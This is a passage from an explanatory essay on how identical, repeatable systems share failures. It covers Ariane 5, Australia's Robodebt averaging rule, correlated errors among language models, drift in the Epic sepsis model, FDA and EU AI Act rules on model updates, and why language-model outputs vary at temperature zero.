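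The flaw had been harmless on Ariane 4, so years of successful flights did not reveal it. In 1992 engineers decided to use software models instead of the real units in the full flight simulations. The Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the failure. Once the rocket was flying, nobody had time to correct anything.

### Robodebt's averaging rule

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally across the year's fortnights, and compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported,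 and demanded money back if they failed to do so.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000. The rule spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, and so counts A$13,000 as income the worker hid while on benefits. Repeating the calculation would give the same answer. The worker might need payslips from several years earlier to disprove the result, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

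Uneven earnings were normal among the people Robodebt examined. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes how social security researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings.

The government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion of debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some did owe money when officials recalculated their debts from actual earnings, but averaging alone gave the government no legal basis for demanding it.

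The error lasted more than four years, even though people had noticed it before the scheme began. In late 2014, the social services department's own lawyers raised concerns that averaging might not fit the legislation, according to the later Royal Commission, which Beach (2026) quotes in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging. After the scheme started, a tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in many individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else.

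The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The scheme resumed and ran until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when about two-thirds of its run remained.

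This happened mainly because officials chose a bad rule, put the burden of proof on people who often could not meet it, and carried on after repeated warnings, rather than because the system was repeatable. A scheme that added random errors to people's incomes would have been no fairer. But the fixed rule made the errors fall on the same kinds of people every time, mainly those with casual or intermittent work. It also meant that checking the outputs for consistency could not reveal the problem, since two people with the same records would receive the same unlawful demand.

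### How shared flaws change the arithmetic

Suppose 1,000 units all receive the same input, and each fails independently with probability 1%. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the operator will usually lose between 7 and 13 units. The chance of losing none is about one in 23,000, and the chance of losing all of them is negligible.

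Now suppose the units are identical and deterministic, and there is a 1% chance that the input lies in their shared failure region. The expected number of failures is still 10, but the actual number will be 0 with probability 99% and 1,000 with probability 1%.

Whether this is worse depends on how harm adds up. If each failure costs A$100 and affects nothing else, an operator who can pay an occasional large bill may not care. Hospitals usually would, because a hospital with spare infusion pumps can replace 10 failed ones but not 1,000. But in some systems identical units are safer. If 1,000 valves all have to open for a process to stop safely, independent failures will almost certainly prevent a safe stop, while a shared flaw will prevent it only once in 100 times. Backups are safer when failures are independent, because they exist so that one unit can fail without causing harm.

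Shared flaws are also harder to learn about from experience. If the 1,000 units receive 100 different inputs, one after another, an operator with independent units will see about 1,000 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate well. An operator with identical units has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failures and may then conclude that the units are excellent, although the expected loss is the same.

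The effect on backups is larger. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if every failure comes from a shared flaw. In the second case, the extra channel protects only against random hardware mistakes. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on products that use machine learning, recommends redundancy for that purpose.

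Most pairs of channels fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checkers make the same mistake. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The table applies the formula to two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

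| Correlation between failures | Chance that both channels fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 (both always fail together) | 1 in 1,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the channels were independent. A developer who relies on two channels to claim one failure in a million therefore needs very good evidence that they are independent, which is hard to collect because joint failures are rare.

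### Separately built systems that share errors

The obvious remedy is to have different people build the second channel. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities separately write a total of 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million test inputs.

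Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's later explanation that some inputs are hard for any program to handle.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programmers were students, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. It does show that having separate teams write two programs doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. Separate development can still help, since far fewer inputs made two programs fail than made one fail.

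Language models might seem more promising, since different companies train them, but the companies use similar methods and much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

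| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common.

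These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same ones more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same error, and this would affect accurate models most. The percentages also leave out how often both models err, which is what the user of a backup needs to know.

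Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms. Each firm picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been unrelated. Shared error accounts for only part of this gap, because some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, and some firms will have picked the same model. Even so, an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low can't count on another firm's model to rank them higher.

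Two studies from 2026 also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

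Choosing a checker from a different model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on true and false claims. One test used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

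The paper concludes that the accuracy of the checker matters more than its model family. That is reasonable for models that make many mistakes, because much of the overlap in their errors would occur even if the errors were independent. It applies less well to safety functions with very low failure rates, where nearly all joint failures come from the correlation. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, reducing the correlation between their failures from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent more than a quarter of their joint failures. They would still fail together about once in 3,800 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

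### When repeatable errors are easier to live with

Supporters of predictable systems have a good reply, which is that a repeatable error is easier to deal with once somebody knows about it. Suppose a hospital scale always reads 2 kilograms too high. Staff can subtract 2 from every reading until a technician adjusts it. If another scale is off by a different amount each time, staff have no fixed correction to apply, though they can reduce the error by averaging several readings. (Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance, and a later section asks which kind capable AI models make.)

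Ariane 5 shows how much repeatability can help investigators. They recovered both guidance units, read the software's state from the units' memory, and reproduced the failure in a simulation using data from the flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reported 45 days after the accident. Its first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, which would prevent this failure on every later flight.

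Australia could also correct many of its errors together because the debts came from one rule. The government could decide in 2020 to reduce all these debts to zero without first arguing over whether each one was wrong. By the time it settled the original class action, it had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had recovered. The correction was still expensive. The Federal Court of Australia described a huge programme to identify the affected debts, and the government paid A$112 million in that settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million.

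Whether these advantages outweigh the concentration of harm depends on how long the fault takes to repair. Suppose a fixed program and a variable one each give ten harmful answers a day. If developers can reproduce the fixed program's fault and repair it within 30 days, it will have given 300 harmful answers. If the variable program's fault takes 300 days to find and repair, it will have given 3,000, so the fixed program is safer. But if nobody corrects the fixed program for four years, it will give about 14,600.

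When a system repeats an error, the cause is easier to find, but people can take longer to notice that something is wrong. A user who gets two different doses for the same patient knows that at least one is wrong, while a user who gets the same wrong dose twice may take the second as confirmation. An identical backup system would produce the same error. To notice it, someone has to compare the output with something outside the system, such as a hand calculation, a different kind of sensor or a worker's payslips.

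The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several such outside checks for automated government decisions. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the agency running the payments alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues. Such alerts matter particularly for a fixed rule, because a single successful appeal may reveal the same error in hundreds of thousands of other cases.

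Early notice is of limited use if the harm is permanent. The Ariane engineers could repair the software for the next flight, but the first rocket was already destroyed. Robodebt's refunds could not undo the years people had spent in hardship and distress. Beach referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt demand, and called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing". The defence is much stronger for a program that files invoices in the wrong folder, because an employee can notice the pattern in a day and move the invoices to the right one.

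Developers can sometimes keep the benefits of repeatability while limiting the harm from a shared flaw. They might install an update on 10 of the 1,000 units and wait a month before installing it on the rest. A flaw that appears in ordinary use will then affect 10 units, and one repair will protect the other 990. This doesn't work for a flaw that stays hidden during the trial and later affects every unit at once. If the software mishandles 29 February and the trial runs in October, all 1,000 units will still fail on the same day.

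## Fixed models meeting changed inputs

A leap day changes a program's inputs suddenly, but inputs can also change gradually and cause failures. Determinism fixes the output for each input, but not which inputs the system will receive. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs a system was built and tested on and those it receives in use.

Suppose a hospital uses a frozen, deterministic model to read chest X-rays. The model misreads 1% of ordinary images and 20% of images that staff take at the bedside with a portable machine. While bedside images make up 5% of the total, the error rate is

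0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The hospital then opens a larger intensive care unit, and bedside images grow to 30% of the total:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%

The model now misreads 670 of every 10,000 images, up from 195, but its output variance on any given input is still zero.

In this example, the operational profile changed and the failure region stayed the same. A failure region can also change while the program stays fixed. A payroll program that deducts tax at 20% becomes wrong for everyone when the government raises the rate to 22%. Medical models can face a similar problem, because a fever and racing pulse may usually indicate a bacterial infection one winter and a new virus the next.

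### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a regression with static coefficients. It combined facts from the patient's record using fixed weights, so the same record should always have produced the same score.

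In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Epic model scored 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

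The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that hospitals had used the model routinely without recognising these failures. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge how a model performs across thousands of patients.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so counting them makes the model look better than it is. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*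 cites an accuracy of 87% for the model, which fell to 63% when testers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

Still, the model's performance depended on the hospital. In external tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

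A model's inputs can change quickly, as they did in the early months of COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

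Some of those extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not measure accuracy. But even correct alerts take up nurses' time, and a hospital that had planned its staffing around the earlier number of alerts would have been unprepared for the increase.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It did better than the old version at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

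It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more alerts than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

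### How performance drifts after release

The sepsis studies mostly compare hospitals, but Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the systems' parameters, input definitions or alert thresholds during that time. The table compares their results before release with those from the seventh month of use onwards.

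| System | AUROC before release | AUROC from month 7 | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope from month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a patient's deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Help with diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk prediction from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. The slope of 0.71 that Kopanitsa reports, combined in the usual way with the other calibration figure given there, implies that patients with a predicted risk of 80% had a real risk of about 65%, while those with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%. A ward that sends a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed limit would send doctors to the wrong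 number of patients, even if the model still ranked patients fairly well.

This decline was more closely associated with missing and late data, such as vital signs not yet entered or laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with changes in the patients' demographics, which had little to do with it. This is useful for monitoring, because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately but may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

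The study covers only four anonymous systems at one organisation, and the associations it found don't prove that the missing data caused the decline. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that developers had retrained, so the study can't show whether updated systems would have done better.

Other evidence is more reassuring about frozen models. Dutta and colleagues ran the second Epic model unchanged for almost six months at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and detected no drift. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that a model for predicting deaths after surgery lost only a little accuracy in later use. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes decline as a potential risk but not inevitable, although it cites a study that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. A regulator probably can't tell from a pre-release test which models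 will stay accurate.

### Hazards when nothing has failed

Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, for systems that do harm while working as designed. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise because the design isn't good enough for the situation or because a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a working sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions and defines the automotive safety integrity levels.

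Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system in relevant scenarios. They might accept the remaining risk only if an automated function is at least as safe as a competent human driver. The range of inputs is therefore central to the safety analysis, whether or not the system is deterministic.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that this analysis should include AI components that have no integrity level. In their example, a feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly computed path out of its lane and hits another vehicle.

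They rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total is 6, one below the threshold for the lowest integrity level, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. They also assume that the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable, although drivers may not know what conditions the feature needs. ISO 21448 still requires further assessment, however often the situation occurs, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

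The example shows that a component without an integrity level can contribute to a crash, but not that it often will. The researchers assume that the remaining risk is too high, but the low rating could be reasonable if the situation is rare. How rare it is depends on where people drive. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where such roads are common, exposure could rise from E2 to E4. That would raise the total to 8, which is level B, even though the software is the same. A tier based on possible harm can therefore also become outdated when inputs change.

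Some of the paper's safeguards require regular updates. One would block full autonomous mode if the car had not synchronised its map in the previous 24 hours, unless it had a sufficiently complete offline map. A frozen map would be perfectly repeatable, but it would become more dangerous as the roads changed.

### The FDA's change control plans

When the patient population changes, the manufacturer of a model that is "locked", as the FDA's 2019 paper defines the term, may want to retrain it, but retraining can require another review. A predetermined change control plan, which grew out of that paper, lets the agency review planned changes in advance.

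FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. Suppose a company has a model for reading X-rays and wants to retrain it once a year. Its plan might allow new parameters but no new uses, require a test on images the model has never seen, and block the update if the model does worse on either ordinary or bedside images. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the product, the company doesn't have to make a new submission for each change the plan describes.

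The FDA published a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and a final text in December 2024. The current version, dated August 2025, covers the agency's three main routes to market for medical devices. It isn't binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that meets the law. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised a document on how regulators can adopt such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

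A plan can cover only changes that someone has thought of. A plan written in 2018 would not have listed COVID-19, although a general plan to retrain on recent patients might still have helped. A plan also lets a manufacturer update a model, which is different from checking whether the model needs an update. The FDA did ask about monitoring after sale in its 2026 paper on generative devices, which also contains the grid that ranks the devices by independence and possible harm.

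### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the same problem by defining which changes require a new assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains the rule in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the legal duties of a provider.

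Because foreseen changes don't count, providers have a reason to describe possible changes broadly at the start.

The boundary is unclear for many common updates. Schnurr considers a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, with new data and video recordings, the change is probably substantial. But the retailer might only retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly alter its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's menu, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr finds no clear general answer for these cases and proposes that official guidelines include criteria, lists of examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines in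 June 2026.

A broad definition would make updating expensive, while a narrow one could let providers change a product a great deal without a new assessment. Existing EU guidance on product law reduces the expense somewhat, because companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This probably helps less with neural networks, because engineers can't easily tell which behaviours retraining has left unchanged.

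Schnurr's hospital example shows why assessing one system at a time may not be enough. One AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. The first system's provider installs an update that its plan allowed, which makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives a different range of scores from the one its developers tested. This distribution shift may make it perform worse, even though the system itself has not changed.

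The Act defines substantial modification as a change to the AI system, so a change in the patients doesn't count, however much performance declines. The Act deals with such cases through separate duties to monitor systems after sale. But a provider whose model is declining still has some reason not to update it, because an unplanned update may lead to a new assessment. Lighter duties for locked systems would strengthen that incentive.

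### Locking a model or updating it

Locking does have a real advantage when inputs change. As long as the X-ray model stays frozen and its error rates within each group of images hold, the hospital can calculate its overall error rate from the share of bedside images:

error rate = 1% + 19% × share of bedside images

If the hospital can accept an error rate of up to 3%, it should act once bedside images exceed about 10.5% of the total. Staff can count those images every day without waiting to find out which readings were wrong. If the model retrained itself every night, the 1% and 20% error rates could soon be out of date.

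This method works only for groups on which someone has already measured a model's performance, so it would not have worked for the first COVID-19 patients.

Updating the model can reduce the error rate itself. Suppose the developers retrain the X-ray model with more bedside images, and its error rate falls from 20% to 5% on those images but rises from 1% to 2% on ordinary ones. If 30% of images are bedside images, the overall error rate falls from 6.7% to 2.9%. If their share later returns to 5%, the updated model's error rate will be 2.15%, slightly worse than the old model's 1.95%. The updated model will also misread some ordinary images that the old one read correctly, which may surprise radiologists who had learned where the old one was weak.

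The second Epic model shows that replacing a poor model can help a great deal. It doesn't show how much retraining alone contributes, because Epic changed the type of model and the training method as well as letting hospitals tune it. The evidence for automatic retraining is weaker still. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that it comes largely from old records, simulations and synthetic data rather than from systems in live use.

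Retraining can also be the wrong remedy. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a decline before deciding whether to retrain. If a model gets worse because laboratory results arrive late, it may be better for the hospital to repair its connection to the laboratory. A model retrained on the incomplete records might adapt to the delay and then perform worse once results arrive on time again.

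Hospitals can make updates safer by first running the new version silently, recording its answers without showing them to clinicians. Mass General Brigham tested the second Epic model this way before considering it for clinical use. During the test, though, patients still rely on the old model. If the hospital with the X-ray model reads 10,000 images a month, a six-month silent test of the better version would mean about 2,280 more misread images than switching immediately.

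## Making language models deterministic and what it changes

Like the first Epic sepsis model, a language model runs on fixed weights, yet most services built on one can give different answers to the same question. Engineers have found the sources of this variation and can now remove nearly all of it. A provider could therefore probably pass a determinism test if required to, but passing would reveal little about how often its service is wrong.

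### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

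If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), summed over every token *j* in the vocabulary

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose a model has written "Take the tablet with" and only two tokens are plausible, "food" with a score of 2 and "water" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "food" has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the decoder simply takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

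At any temperature above zero, the decoder draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. In theory, an operator can make a language model deterministic by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed. In practice, the scores behind the probabilities vary slightly between runs because of differences in rounding.

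Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 makes 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

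The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up each sum to suit the size of the batch. When there are enough requests to keep the chip busy, the software may add 1,000 numbers as a single group. When there are fewer, it may split the numbers into four groups of 250, add up the groups at the same time and then combine the subtotals. A user's scores therefore depend slightly on how many other people sent requests at the same time.

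Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got identical results every time. The server as a whole can be deterministic, since the same batch of requests produces the same answers, but each user controls only one request in the batch. Engineers call a calculation batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

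Batching is not the only reason outputs vary. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran a single prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 chip with nothing else in the batch and still got different texts until they switched off one of the default routines. At the 280th token, one score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, so a different token ranked first.

One changed token can change everything after it, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens and had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

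Agents have further sources of variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing a seed does not stop a web page or database record from changing between runs. An agent that checks a customer's account before deciding on a refund may therefore act differently on a later run, even if its model is deterministic.

### How much answers vary at temperature zero

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless.

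Variation can also affect whether an answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (June 2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit number format, with the more precise 32-bit format FP32. In BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero.

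The 9.15-point variation in accuracy is an extreme case. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because they write long answers and often have two nearly equal candidates for the next token. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point.

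Near-ties like these account for most of the effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, January 2026) measured token probabilities rather than finished texts. The researchers ran test questions 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 on four types of chip. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip, and the variation grew with batch size.

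The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains this. Suppose there are two candidate tokens and rounding raises one's score by 0.1 relative to the other's. If that token's probability was 50%, it rises to 52.5%, but if it was 99%, it rises only to 99.09%. Rounding can therefore change which of two likely tokens is chosen, but it will almost never lead to a very unlikely one being chosen.

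*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether repeatability removes errors. It tested models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, with requests sent 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With ordinary software, changing the number of simultaneous requests altered the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B and the final answer to 33 problems. For Llama 3.1 70B, it altered the text of 484 answers and the final answer to 16 problems.

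They then repeated the test with two kinds of deterministic software, a mode built into SGLang (an open-source program for running language models) and their own system, Detent. The table shows how many problems Qwen3-30B got wrong, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Software | 8 at a time | 64 at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGLang | 83 | 80 | 79 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 84 | 84 | 84 |
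| Detent | 86 | 77 | 77 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. With SGLang's deterministic mode, the model gave the same 84 wrong answers under every load. With the ordinary software, it gave about as many wrong answers, but not always to the same problems. Detent's count changed after the first column because the researchers had tuned it separately for each load, which changed the order in which it added numbers.

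A small change in the text an agent generates can change the action it takes. When Qi and colleagues changed only the make-up of the batch, a model produced a different instruction to a software tool on 2 of 188 test queries, or about 1%. That rate might not matter for a calendar assistant but could for an agent that orders medication.

### What exact repeatability costs

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant versions of the main calculations, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, ordinary software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after one improvement. SGLang's deterministic mode builds on these calculations, according to Xin and colleagues.

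Batch-invariant software slows down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured this with 11 simultaneous requests. Ordinary SGLang produced 931 tokens per second, but the whole batch slowed to 415 when one request had to be deterministic.

The LLM-42 system makes output deterministic only when a request specifies it. The server first generates text in the usual fast way. It then recalculates the latest few dozen tokens in a batch of fixed size, in which the order of addition never changes. If the two versions match, the server releases the text. Otherwise it goes back to the last token that matched, takes the next one from the recalculation and continues. When one request in 11 was deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

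Other researchers fix the shape of the batch instead of rewriting the calculations. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with dummy entries. Qi and colleagues give the protected request a slot of constant width, so changes in the other requests don't affect how the chip adds up that request's numbers. Xin and colleagues found that many fast calculations are already batch-invariant, and that variation enters when the software selects among them. Detent fixes those selections in advance.

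| Tested by | Method | Requests made repeatable | Cost |
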